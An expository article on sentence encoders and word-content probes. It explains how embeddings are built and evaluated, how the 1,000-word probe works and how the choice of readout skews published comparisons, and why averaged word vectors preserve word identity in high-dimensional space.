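# What word-content probes show about sentence encoders, and why high scores need not mean good sentence meaning

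## Sentence encoders, probes and the puzzle of word content

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence of any length into one vector, called the sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers whose length is always the same. Web search, recommendation systems and chatbots that look up documents before they answer all rely on embeddings, largely because comparing two vectors takes so little computation. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) report in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, which means comparing about 50 million pairs, took around 65 hours when a large network had to process every pair afresh. Encoding each sentence once and then comparing the vectors took about five seconds.

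The drawback of embeddings is that they are opaque. Nobody can look at 768 numbers and see whether they record that the sentence was about a dog, that its verb was in the past tense or that it had nine words. A word-content probe tests for the most basic information an embedding could hold, which is the identity of the sentence's words. The probe is a small classifier that receives only the embedding and tries to predict a word that the sentence contained.

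### From a sentence to one vector

An encoder first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which much later work builds on, uses a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so it splits a rare word into several pieces. Many encoders also add a marker token at the start or the end. Without markers, "Dogs chase cats" becomes three tokens.

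A lookup table then supplies a vector for each token. The simplest encoders leave that vector unchanged, so "chase" has the same numbers in every sentence. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots, passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a process called attention mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, so "chase" next to "dogs" ends up with different numbers from "Chase" next to "bank".

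The encoder now has one vector per token, and pooling turns these into a single vector for the sentence. Suppose each token vector had only two numbers, say (2, 0) for "dogs", (1, 3) for "chase" and (3, 0) for "cats". Mean pooling averages each position and gives (2, 1). Max pooling keeps the largest value in each position and gives (3, 3). An encoder can also keep only one token's vector, for instance the last, which here is (3, 0). This makes little sense with fixed word vectors, because it loses every other word, but in a transformer the last token's vector already contains some information from the tokens before it.

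Real encoders do the same with longer vectors. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Google model that gives each token 512 numbers, runs the sequence through 24 transformer layers and averages the resulting token vectors. A linear map then expands the average to 768 numbers, whether the text is three words or several pages long. A final step divides the vector by its length, so that every embedding has length 1.

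### Scoring an encoder on meaning

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. "Dogs chase cats", mean-pooled to (2, 1), has a cosine of 0.8 with a sentence at (1, 2). With a sentence at (4, 2) the cosine is exactly 1, because that vector is twice as long but points the same way.

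Semantic textual similarity (STS) tests check such cosines against human judgement. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) sets out the rating scale for a yearly STS competition, from 0 for no overlap in meaning to 5 for the same meaning. In its guide for raters, "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" score 5, though they share no content word. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" score only 2, though their wording is much closer. For most of the 2017 test, five people rated each pair, and the average of their ratings became the correct answer.

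To score an encoder, researchers embed both sentences of every pair, compute the cosines, and compare them with the human ratings, without training anything on top of the embeddings. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the pairs by cosine agrees with their order by rating. Perfect agreement gives 1, and papers often multiply the score by 100. Since only the order counts, an encoder whose cosines all fall between 0.6 and 0.9 can still get a perfect score.

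Older results often use Pearson's correlation instead, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Pearson scores should not be compared directly with rank correlations, because the two can respond differently to the same change. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, converted each cosine into an angle before scoring and found that this worked better on average than the raw cosine. The conversion could not have changed a rank correlation, because it keeps the pairs in the same order. Reimers and Gurevych consider Pearson badly suited to STS.

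The organisers of the 2017 STS competition tested how well a system could score using shared words alone. Their baseline gave each sentence a vector with one position for every word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the word was present and 0 if not, and compared two sentences by the cosine of their vectors. It used no information about what the words meant. For pairs in two languages, a translation system first put everything into English. The baseline's average correlation with human ratings was 53.7 out of 100, which would have placed it 23rd among the 44 systems that entered every main track. A system can therefore do fairly well on STS by recording only which words a sentence contains, though the best systems did much better, scoring around 73.

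The choice of pooling can change the score as much as the choice of network. Reimers and Gurevych tested BERT without further training on seven STS datasets and averaged its rank correlations. It scored 54.81 with mean pooling but 29.19 with the vector of the CLS token, a marker placed at the start of the sentence.

Transfer tasks instead measure whether an embedding is useful as input to a classifier. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) puts the common ones into a single toolkit, so that small differences in set-up would stop giving laboratories different results. One task is to tell whether a film review is positive or negative. Another is to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, so that "What are the twin cities?" belongs under places. SentEval keeps the encoder frozen, so its weights do not change, and trains a simple classifier on the embeddings. The classifier is either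 logistic regression, which separates two classes with one flat boundary, or a neural network with one hidden layer. The score is the share of test sentences that it classifies correctly.

When a task concerns two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other, the classifier receives both embeddings along with their difference and product at each position. SentEval uses the same inputs for two similarity datasets, SICK-R and the STS Benchmark, where it trains a model to predict the human rating. For the yearly STS sets from 2012 to 2016, it just computes the cosine between the two embeddings. Two "similarity" results may therefore rest on different readouts, that is, different ways of turning an embedding into an answer.

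### Why researchers turned to probes

By 2016 the standard way to compare encoders was by their scores on tasks like these. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, objected that this was too coarse, because it ranked the encoders without showing what information their embeddings held. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, made the point with a sentence from a transfer task: "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but doesn't need to". A classifier may correctly label it as opinion rather than fact, but it is hard to say how. The embedding may capture the speaker's attitude, or a few telltale words may be enough. They also cited earlier work on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in which checking only for negation words gave good accuracy.

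A probe tests whether sentence embeddings encode one particular property, such as the tense of the main verb. Researchers freeze the encoder, embed many sentences for which they know the property, and train a small classifier to predict it from the embedding. They then test the classifier on new sentences and compare its accuracy with guessing. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences for each property. Adi and colleagues stated the premise behind the method: if no classifier can predict the property from the vector, the vector does not contain it, or at least not in a form likely to be useful. The method needs only the vectors, so it can compare encoders whose internal workings have nothing in common.

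Probing soon showed that an average of word vectors carries information about how many words went into it, which Adi and colleagues had not expected. A score on film reviews would hardly have revealed this. Adi and colleagues sorted sentences into eight groups by length. Always choosing the largest group would give 20% accuracy, but a classifier given the averages found the right group 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the number of dimensions. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so the classifier was not inferring length from the particular words. The size of the vector explains much of the result. As more word vectors enter an average, their positive and negative entries cancel more fully, and the average shrinks.

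Besides sentence length, Adi and colleagues probed for word order and word identity. Conneau and colleagues extended the set to ten probing tasks, from surface properties to grammar and signs of odd meaning. One of these is the now usual form of the word-content task, in which the probe predicts which of 1,000 mid-frequency words a sentence contains.

### The encoders

Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, tested eleven encoders, counting variants, on SentEval and the ten probing tasks, including many of the older encoders that recur in this literature.

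The simplest encoders average fixed word vectors. GloVe learns its vectors from counts of which words occur together in a large body of text. FastText also uses spelling, breaking each word into short letter sequences, which helps with rare words. In both cases, the sentence embedding is the mean of the word vectors and contains 300 numbers.

Power means, or p-mean, extend this idea. Rücklé, Eger and colleagues (2018), in *Concatenated Power Mean Word Embeddings as Universal Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations*, noted that the ordinary mean is one member of a family. For numbers x₁ to xₙ, the power mean is

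((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

and p = 1 gives the ordinary average. As p goes to minus infinity the formula yields the smallest value, and as p goes to plus infinity the largest. Their encoder computes all three and joins them end to end. The toy vectors for "Dogs chase cats" would become (1, 0) for the minimum, (2, 1) for the mean and (3, 3) for the maximum, six numbers in place of two. It does this for four different sets of 300-number word vectors, which makes 3,600 numbers per sentence. The larger size was part of the point, since Rücklé and colleagues thought it unfair to set averages of 300 numbers against rivals with 4,096.

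Skip-Thought learns from the order of sentences in books. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder together with a second network to reconstruct a sentence's neighbours from its embedding. The version that Perone and colleagues tested represents each sentence with 4,800 numbers.

InferSent, introduced in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017), was trained on 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. Its network processes a sentence word by word in both directions, then max-pools the results into 4,096 numbers.

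Google's Universal Sentence Encoder is trained on both web text and the same labelled pairs, and its embeddings have 512 numbers. One version is a transformer, which adds up its word vectors and divides by the square root of the sentence length. The other needs less computation. It averages vectors for words and pairs of adjacent words, then puts the average through a further network.

BERT is a transformer trained mainly to predict words hidden from a text. It produces a vector for each token but was not designed to produce one for the whole sentence. People used its CLS vector as a sentence vector anyway, although Devlin and colleagues had warned in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training. Sentence-BERT pools BERT's token vectors, by default taking their mean, and trains the whole network on labelled sentence pairs so that cosines between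 its embeddings track similarity of meaning.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) divides current embedding models into two broad groups, those that start from BERT-type encoders and those that adapt large generative language models. EmbeddingGemma 2 is in the second group. Its developers started from Google's Gemma 4, in which each token could draw only on the tokens before it, and removed that restriction. In *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba kept the restriction in their models. They add an end marker to the text and use its vector, because the marker comes last and can draw on everything before it. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and gives 4,096 numbers per text.

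One can also pool the vectors of an ordinary language model without extra training. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-based Embeddings* that the last token's vector is tuned to predict the next word, so two sentences about quite different things can have similar vectors if both are likely to continue in the same way.

Researchers now compare such models on MTEB, a much larger benchmark than SentEval. MTEB's multilingual edition covers more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Like SentEval, MTEB uses accuracy for classification and rank correlation for STS.

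In the comparison by Perone and colleagues, p-mean had the highest word-content score, identifying the right word for 98.85% of the test sentences. But it did not come first on any of the nine classification tasks or the seven similarity tasks.

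## How the word-content probe is built and scored

The 98.85% for p-mean comes from the 1,000-word version of the test. In an earlier version, the probe only predicted whether a given word was in the sentence, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. Even within one version, scores vary with the classifier. Two research groups that probed averaged GloVe vectors for the same 1,000 words got scores eight points apart.

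### Yes or no about one word

Adi and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a sentence contains a given word from the sentence's embedding and the word's vector. They used 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia for training. For the sentence "Dogs chase cats", the right answer is yes for "chase" and no for "piano". Half the examples are yes and half are no, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The choice of negative words takes some care. The positive words come from real sentences, so common words turn up among them often. If the negative words came at random from a dictionary, most would be words like "quokka", which hardly ever occur as positives. The probe could then score well above 50% by learning which words tend to be positives, without using the sentence embedding at all. Adi and colleagues therefore used as negatives only words that are positives for other sentences. The vector for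 "piano" now comes with a yes for some sentences and a no for others, and only the sentence embedding can settle which it is. (The shortcut vanishes completely only if each word is a positive as often as a negative. A word that is a positive nine times out of ten still gives the answer away most of the time.)

The probe also has to relate its two inputs to each other, which a linear classifier cannot do if it simply receives them end to end. Its score would have the form

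a · s + c · w + d

where s is the sentence embedding, w is the word's vector, and training sets a, c and d. The part that depends on the word is the same for every sentence. Such a classifier would have to rate "piano" above "chase" for all sentences or for none. This version of the test therefore needs a network with at least one hidden layer, which can compute something from both inputs together.

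Conneau and colleagues objected to giving the probe a word vector, because the result then depends on more than the sentence embedding. When the probe fails, the sentence embedding may have lost the word, but the word's vector may also be poor or bear little relation to the sentence embedding. This problem is smallest when the sentence embedding is an average of word vectors, since the vector of every word in the sentence is part of that average. With BERT, it is not obvious which vector to supply, because the vector for "chase" depends on the sentence around it.

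### One word out of 1,000

Conneau and colleagues' probe receives only the sentence embedding. They ranked the words in a large collection of books by frequency and took the 1,000 words between ranks 2,000 and 3,000. They collected sentences of 5 to 28 words that contain exactly one of these words, aiming for the same number of sentences for each word. Perone and colleagues give the example "She eyed him skeptically", for which the right answer is "eyed".

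The 100,000 training sentences include about 100 for each word, and the 10,000 test sentences include about ten. Another 10,000 sentences are used to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation. Each sentence contains exactly one listed word, so it has one right answer. The probe gains little by favouring the more common words because the classes are about the same size.

The probe no longer needs a word vector because the words have become the classes. For each word k on the list, the classifier learns a weight vector w_k, as long as the embedding, and a single number b_k. Given the embedding s, it computes a score for every word,

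z_k = w_k · s + b_k

and turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | s) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

This last step is the softmax function, and the classifier is logistic regression extended from two classes to many. It predicts the word with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p(correct word | s) over the training sentences, usually with a penalty on large weights.

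Suppose the list has only three words, the embedding is (2, 1), as for "Dogs chase cats" in the earlier example, and every b_k is zero. If the trained weight vectors are (1, 0) for "chase", (0, 1) for "river" and (1, −2) for "music", the three scores are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier predicts "chase". Further training on this sentence would raise the probability of "chase".

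The weight vector w_k replaces the word vector of the earlier design, but the classifier learns it from the training sentences that contain the word. The classifier multiplies w_k by s when it computes the score, so a linear classifier is enough. If logistic regression finds the right word for most test sentences, the embedding holds word identity in a form that a linear classifier can recover. Unlike a yes-or-no probe, which can test any word that has a vector, this probe can test only the words on its list.

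Guessing among 1,000 equally common words gives 0.1% accuracy, and Perone and colleagues measured 0.12% for random vectors. Conneau and colleagues report 0.5% for always choosing the most common word, which suggests that their classes were not perfectly equal. All three figures are far below the 50% that guessing gives on the yes-or-no test. The 1,000-word task is also more demanding. A yes-or-no probe that wrongly accepted one absent word in ten would accept about 100 of the 999 listed words absent from a typical sentence.

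The 1,000-word task is still in use. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applies it to the layers of language models, with the same numbers of training and test sentences. It trains a linear probe on the last token's vector for 15 passes through the data.

### Reference scores

Conneau and colleagues put the human score at 100%, because a patient person could get every sentence right by looking for the listed words. They also tested a Naive Bayes classifier that uses the words themselves instead of an embedding, and it scored 97.8%. Its input is a tf-idf weight for each word, which is higher if the word is frequent in the sentence and lower if it occurs in many sentences. The classifier learns how typical each word is of each of the 1,000 classes, then adds up the evidence from all the words in a sentence.

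The classifier presumably loses the other 2.2 points because it adds up evidence from every word in the sentence. If the other words often appeared by chance with a different listed word in training, they can outweigh the listed word that is actually there. The score fell to 95.0% when Conneau and colleagues added pairs of neighbouring words to the evidence, which fits this explanation. The 97.8% is therefore a reference point that an encoder can exceed, and p-mean does so with 98.85%, although its classifier is never given the words.

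An average of fastText vectors scored 91.6%. Conneau and colleagues fed the same vectors into three types of network, leaving some untrained and training the others on seven tasks. The resulting embeddings scored from 8.7% to 88.8%, so every encoder did worse than the average of its input vectors.

### The same encoder with a different readout

Conneau and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer as the readout for nine of their ten probing tasks. For the tenth, word content, they used logistic regression because it gave consistently better results. This exception is easy to miss because it appears in an appendix, while the caption of their main table mentions only the network. The word-content figures in that table are identical to those in a separate table of logistic regression results, which confirms that they come from logistic regression. Perone and colleagues did the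 same. Their tables also reflect this, since the word-content figures under "network" and "logistic regression" agree in every row but one, where they differ by 0.01.

Wang and Kuo (2020), in *SBERT-WK*, chose differently. Their paper introduces an encoder that combines the token vectors from several layers of BERT, and it compares this encoder with older ones on the ten probing tasks. For the sake of a simple and fair comparison, they write, they used the same network with 50 hidden units for every task, including word content. The encoders that appear in both papers have these word-content scores, in per cent:

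| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | Perone and colleagues | Wang and Kuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 300 | 88.69 | 80.61 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder (transformer) | 512 | 54.19 | 54.19 |
| p-mean | 3,600 | 98.85 | 98.85 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 95.18 | 89.74 |
| Skip-Thought | 4,800 | 79.64 | 79.64 |

Averaged GloVe scores eight points lower on word content in the later paper. The different readout is very likely the reason, because both papers used a 50-unit network for the other nine probing tasks, and their GloVe results on those tasks never differ by more than 1.3 points. FastText supports this explanation, since Conneau and colleagues and Perone and colleagues both used logistic regression for its word-content score and obtained similar results, 91.6% and 91.09%. InferSent also scores lower in the later paper, but its results on some other tasks differ by several points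 too, so the two papers may have tested different versions of it.

The remaining three rows match to the second decimal on all ten probing tasks, a total of 30 identical figures. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce that, so Wang and Kuo appear to have taken these rows from the earlier paper. If so, their table mixes two readouts. The word-content scores of p-mean, Skip-Thought and the Universal Sentence Encoder come from logistic regression, and the rest come from the network.

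Some comparisons within the table are therefore misleading. GloVe beats Skip-Thought by nine points when both use logistic regression, but by only one point in the table. Wang and Kuo's own encoder scores 77.50%, two points below Skip-Thought, and using the same readout for both might well reverse the order. The p-mean and BERT scores also come from different readouts, although a change of eight points would not close the gap of nearly 38 between them. The rows that Wang and Kuo computed themselves, including those for BERT and Sentence-BERT, should still be comparable with one another.

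### Why 50 hidden units are too few

It may seem odd that a neural network does worse than logistic regression, since a hidden layer usually lets a classifier do more. The 50-unit network first computes

h = σ(A s + a)

where σ is a fixed non-linear function and h has only 50 entries. It then scores each word as v_k · h + b_k. Whatever the length of the embedding, all the information that reaches the 1,000 word scores has to pass through those 50 numbers.

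Having only 50 dimensions doesn't prevent a probe from predicting the tense of the main verb, because there are only two classes and a single number can separate them. For 1,000 words, each weight vector v_k needs its own direction in those 50 dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, positive or negative, which is 0.06 for the 300 dimensions of GloVe and 0.14 for 50. The weight vectors therefore overlap more in 50 dimensions, and an h that gives "eyed" a high score also gives fairly high scores to words with similar weight vectors.

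The task is still possible with the narrow layer. Even in two dimensions, 1,000 arrows can all point in different directions, but the gaps between them are so small that a slight disturbance moves the answer to a neighbour. In a sentence embedding, the other words cause such a disturbance. On averaged GloVe, the 50-unit network also has fewer weights to adjust than logistic regression (66,050 versus 301,000).

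A wider hidden layer helps the probe, but perhaps not enough. Conneau and colleagues tried networks with 50, 100 and 200 hidden units and still preferred logistic regression for word content.

Training time may have added to the gap. Wang and Kuo report four epochs of training, which normally means four passes through the data. But in the SentEval documentation, Conneau and Kiela explain that the toolkit's usual setting of 4 means four passes per epoch, and that training continues until accuracy on held-out sentences stops improving. If Wang and Kuo's network had only four passes, it may have stopped training too early. Conneau and Kiela also recommend a network for the probing tasks without mentioning the exception for word content, so anyone who followed the documentation would have used the less suitable readout.

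### Vector size, classifier and amount of training data

A longer embedding gives logistic regression more weights to fit, because each w_k grows with it. The classifier has about 3.6 million weights for p-mean's 3,600-number embedding, twelve times as many as for averaged GloVe. Perone and colleagues attribute p-mean's high word-content score to its joining several kinds of average end to end. The three encoders in their comparison that average a single set of 300-number word vectors scored between 88.69% and 91.09%.

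Length alone does not guarantee a high score, though. Skip-Thought has the longest embeddings in that comparison but scored lower than any of those three. ELMo, a 2018 network that gives words different vectors in different contexts, scored 72.78% with the 1,024 numbers of its top layer and 89.90% with the 3,072 numbers of all three layers. But the added layers include one that processes each word separately from its context, so the longer embedding also differs in content, and either difference could explain the higher score.

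A fairer test varies the embedding size and keeps the type of network the same. Conneau and colleagues did this for InferSent's type of network. Larger embeddings improved the probing results when they trained the network on labelled sentence pairs, but not when they trained it to translate English into French.

The readout would matter little if it moved every encoder's score by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether this happens. They probed seven encoders, with embeddings of 300 to 4,096 numbers, on nine English tasks, including word content. They used four classifiers: logistic regression, a neural network, Naive Bayes and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained each classifier on six training sets, from 2,000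 to 100,000 sentences. For every pair of set-ups, they correlated the encoders' results and averaged the correlations over the tasks.

With the classifier fixed, encoder rankings from different numbers of training sentences had an average rank correlation of about 0.8, except with Naive Bayes, where it was 0.63. Changing the classifier affected the rankings more. Rankings by logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.78 with those by the network, 0.60 with the random forest and only 0.15 with Naive Bayes. These averages somewhat understate the agreement, because Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero unless it passed a loose significance test, which with seven encoders sets most values below about 0.55 to zero. Even so, the choice of classifier can change which of two encoders ranks higher.

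Eger and colleagues also looked for the set-up whose rankings agreed best with those of all the others. Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences came first, narrowly, with 7.6 out of a possible 9. Rankings from training sets of 2,000 and 100,000 sentences agreed least with the rest, and 100,000 is SentEval's standard. This is partly expected, since the smallest and largest sets differ most from the others. Eger and colleagues also warn that agreement is not the same as accuracy. A large training set could produce an unusual ranking because it lets the classifier find information it would miss with smaller sets. It could also let a powerful classifier learn the task largely by itself, which researchers check for with control tasks.

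The advice to use 10,000 sentences is doubtful for word content, because it rests on an average over nine tasks, most of which have few classes. 10,000 sentences provide 5,000 examples of each class in a two-class task, but only ten examples of each word in the word-content task, and 2,000 sentences provide only two. Eger and colleagues allowed for this in Turkish, Russian and Georgian, where they had only about 10,000 sentences per task, by cutting the list from 1,000 words to 30. Guessing is right about 3% of the time with 30 equally common words and 0.1% of the time with 1,000, so those scores cannot be compared with the English ones.

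### What the task leaves out

The list leaves out the most common words, some of which matter a great deal for meaning, such as "not", "no", "all" and "before". An encoder could lose every "not" and still score 100%, although "The bank is not open" and "The bank is open" mean opposite things.

Rare words are missing too, including most names and technical terms, which people often search for. BERT and similar models split such words into several tokens but probably keep most of the listed words whole. The task therefore gives little evidence about whether an embedding preserves words that are split.

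The probe also has to identify only one word in each test sentence. For a 15-word sentence, the score does not depend on whether the other 14 words are recoverable, so a result of 98.85% does not mean that anyone could reconstruct the sentence from its embedding. The test sentences have at most 28 words, far fewer than the pages of text that people now give to embedding models.

The right answer is the same whether the listed word occurs once or twice in the sentence. The scoring gives no partial credit for a word with a similar meaning. If the sentence contains "eyed" and the probe predicts "watched", that counts as just as wrong as an unrelated word like "potato", even though an embedding that led to "watched" would have kept much of the meaning.

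The probe can sometimes identify a word that the embedding doesn't encode. "Skeptically" makes "eyed" more likely than most of the other 999 words, so the probe would still do better than chance on an embedding that had lost "eyed" but kept the words around it.

The score does not depend on word sense. If "pitch" were on the list, it would be the right answer both for a sentence about a singer's voice and for one about a football field. Distinguishing the two senses therefore gives an encoder no advantage in this task over fixed word vectors such as GloVe's, which do not distinguish them.

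## Why averaging word vectors preserves word identity

An average of fixed word vectors is about the simplest sentence encoder. It ignores grammar, word order and context, and it represents a 15-word sentence with only as many numbers as a single word. These averages still score around 90% on the 1,000-word task, mainly because the vectors of different words can overlap so little in a space with hundreds of dimensions that each word leaves a recognisable trace in the average.

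### One-hot vectors

The easiest case is the one-hot vector, which has a position for every word in the vocabulary, with 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the average for "Dogs chase cats" has 1/3 in three positions and 0 in the rest, so the nonzero positions show exactly which words are in the sentence. A linear probe for "chase" needs only a weight of 1 at that word's position and 0 elsewhere. Its output is 1/3 for this sentence and 0 for any sentence without "chase".

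The words in a sum of one-hot vectors can be identified exactly because one-hot vectors are all perpendicular. A 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 perpendicular vectors, far fewer than the number of English words, but it has room for a great many nearly perpendicular ones. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, study memory models that store several items as a single sum of vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, comparing the sum with each item's vector identifies the stored items perfectly. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and their small overlaps add noise that limits how many items one sum can hold.

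### Signal and noise in a dense average

Suppose that each word has a random vector of length 1 with d numbers, and that a sentence consists of n different words with vectors v_1 to v_n. Its embedding is

s = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n

To test for a word, take the dot product of its vector with s. For the first word of the sentence this gives

v_1 · s = 1/n + (v_1 · v_2 + … + v_1 · v_n) / n

The 1/n term is the signal. It is the word's dot product with itself, which is 1, divided by n. The rest is noise from the other words. For a word that does not occur in the sentence, there is only noise.

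Each dot product between two different words is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√d. Since the signs vary, the products partly cancel, so n of them add up to about √n/√d. After division by n, the noise is about 1/√(nd). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

(1/n) / (1/√(nd)) = √(d/n)

For a sentence of 15 words and vectors of 300 numbers, the signal is 0.067 and the noise is about 0.015, a ratio of about 4.5. That is ample for a decision about one word, but in the word-content task the right word has to score higher than 999 absent ones. The highest of 999 noise scores is typically about 3.2 times the usual size of the noise. The right word scores above that by 1.2 times the usual noise on average, but its own score also varies by about the usual noise, so an absent word sometimes scores highest.

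Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, give a formula for the chance that the right item beats all its competitors. With m candidates and a signal-to-noise ratio r, it is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + r)^(m−1) dh

Here φ is the normal bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value falls below x. The exponent is m − 1 because the right item has that many competitors. For 1,000 candidates and a ratio of 4.5, the formula gives about 88%. With 3,600 numbers per vector, the ratio rises to about 15.5, nearly five times the highest expected noise score, and errors practically disappear.

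At 300 dimensions, the result of the same formula falls sharply with sentence length, from 98% for 10 words to 73% for 20 and 51% for 28, the longest sentences in the task.

### How well the estimate fits real encoders

The measured scores are 91.6% for averaged fastText, which has 300 dimensions, and 98.85% for p-mean, which has 3,600. The estimate matches this pattern, but its close agreement at 300 dimensions is partly luck. The calculation assumes that every sentence has 15 words, while the real ones have 5 to 28, and it simplifies both the word vectors and the probe.

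Training gives related words similar vectors, so a sentence containing "cat" also gets a higher score for "dog". This makes the noise worse than in the calculation, which assumed random vectors. A trained probe can remove some of this noise because its weights for a word can differ from the word's own vector. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. A probe for "cat" with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat", 0 for "dog", and 1 for the sum of the two vectors.

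*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes this point more generally. The weights that detect a feature must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features to read it accurately, but those vectors may overlap heavily with one another. With 300 dimensions and thousands of words, no set of weights can be perpendicular to every other word's vector. Logistic regression can at least suppress the words that would cause the most mistakes, such as very common ones.

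The calculation is even rougher for p-mean, because its 3,600 numbers are not independent. They are the minimum, mean and maximum of the same four sets of word vectors, and the derivation does not apply to the minimum and maximum because they are not sums. The four means alone make up 1,200 numbers, which would put the score close to 100% for independent random vectors. By the formula, about 480 independent dimensions would be enough to score 98.85% on 15-word sentences. Some of p-mean's remaining errors may also come from the probe, which has only about 100 training sentences per word.

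### How the required size grows

The highest of m noise scores grows very slowly with m, roughly as √(2 ln m). For the signal to stay above it, d must be at least about 2n ln m. Doubling the length of the sentence doubles the number of dimensions needed, as does going from 1,000 candidate words to a million.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a stricter version, in which every present word has to be separable from every absent one. For a sum of random unit vectors in which each word occurs once, and with a cut-off halfway between 0 and 1, the result implies that

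d ≥ 8n ln(2m/δ)

is enough, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 15 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 and a failure rate of 1%, this comes to about 2,000 dimensions. The bound is cautious. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, Vompa found that an estimate based on the normal distribution came close to the actual failure rate when failures were rare.

Such guarantees hold for a typical set of words. A set is much harder to read if its words' overlaps with some absent word all have the same sign. The overlaps then add up instead of cancelling, so the noise in the average is about 1/√d and the ratio falls from √(d/n) to √d/n. To keep the ratio constant, d has to grow with n². Garg and colleagues show that a linear readout needs nearly this many dimensions if it has to work for every possible set of n items out of m. About n² log m dimensions are enough, and no arrangement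 of the vectors works with fewer than about (n²/log n) log(m/n). If the readout can be non-linear, about n log(m/n) dimensions are enough for every set.

The words in a real sentence are often related in meaning. A sentence about cooking may contain several words whose vectors all point partly towards "oven", which would make "oven" look present when it isn't. The theory for random vectors therefore does not establish how well averages of trained vectors preserve the words of actual text.

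### Recovering the whole bag of words

Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, studied this with methods from compressed sensing, the theory of how to reconstruct a long vector that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. Let x be the bag of words, a vector with one position for each word in the vocabulary that counts how often the word occurs. Let A be a matrix whose columns are the word vectors. The sum of the word vectors in a text is then

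z = Ax

and the average is the same vector divided by the number of words. Since the vocabulary is much larger than the embedding, infinitely many vectors x would give the same z. But a sentence uses very few of the words in the language, so the solution with few non-zero entries is likely to be the right one. A standard method, called basis pursuit, chooses the solution whose entries have the smallest total absolute value.

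Arora and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier can solve a task from the full bag of words, a linear classifier trained on sums of random word vectors does nearly as well, provided the vectors have enough dimensions. The gap shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The number needed rises roughly in proportion to the length of the longest text, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

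The proof uses the fact that the random matrix almost preserves the lengths of vectors with few non-zero entries, and therefore the dot products between bags of words. The weights of a trained linear classifier can be written as a combination of its training examples, so its scores depend only on these dot products and barely change when sums of word vectors replace the full bags of words. Deciding whether a sentence contains "eyed" is a linear task of this kind, because it needs a weight on only one position of the bag of words.

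The theorem doesn't cover GloVe or fastText, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors and the lengths are no longer preserved. To test how well such vectors store words, Arora and colleagues tried to recover the bags of words of film reviews from their summed vectors. The trained vectors needed only half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect recovery, although they lack the properties on which the standard theory of recovery relies. This advantage disappeared for artificial texts made of randomly chosen words, where 200-dimensional trained vectors did worse than random ones.

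Arora and colleagues also state exactly when recovery succeeds for a version of basis pursuit that allows no negative word counts. A flat boundary must pass through the vectors of all the words in the text and leave the origin and all other word vectors on one side. Words that often occur together have vectors that lie close together, which plausibly makes them easier to separate from the rest of the vocabulary. The vectors of randomly chosen words are scattered, with other words' vectors between them. Arora and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and leave a rigorous one to later work.

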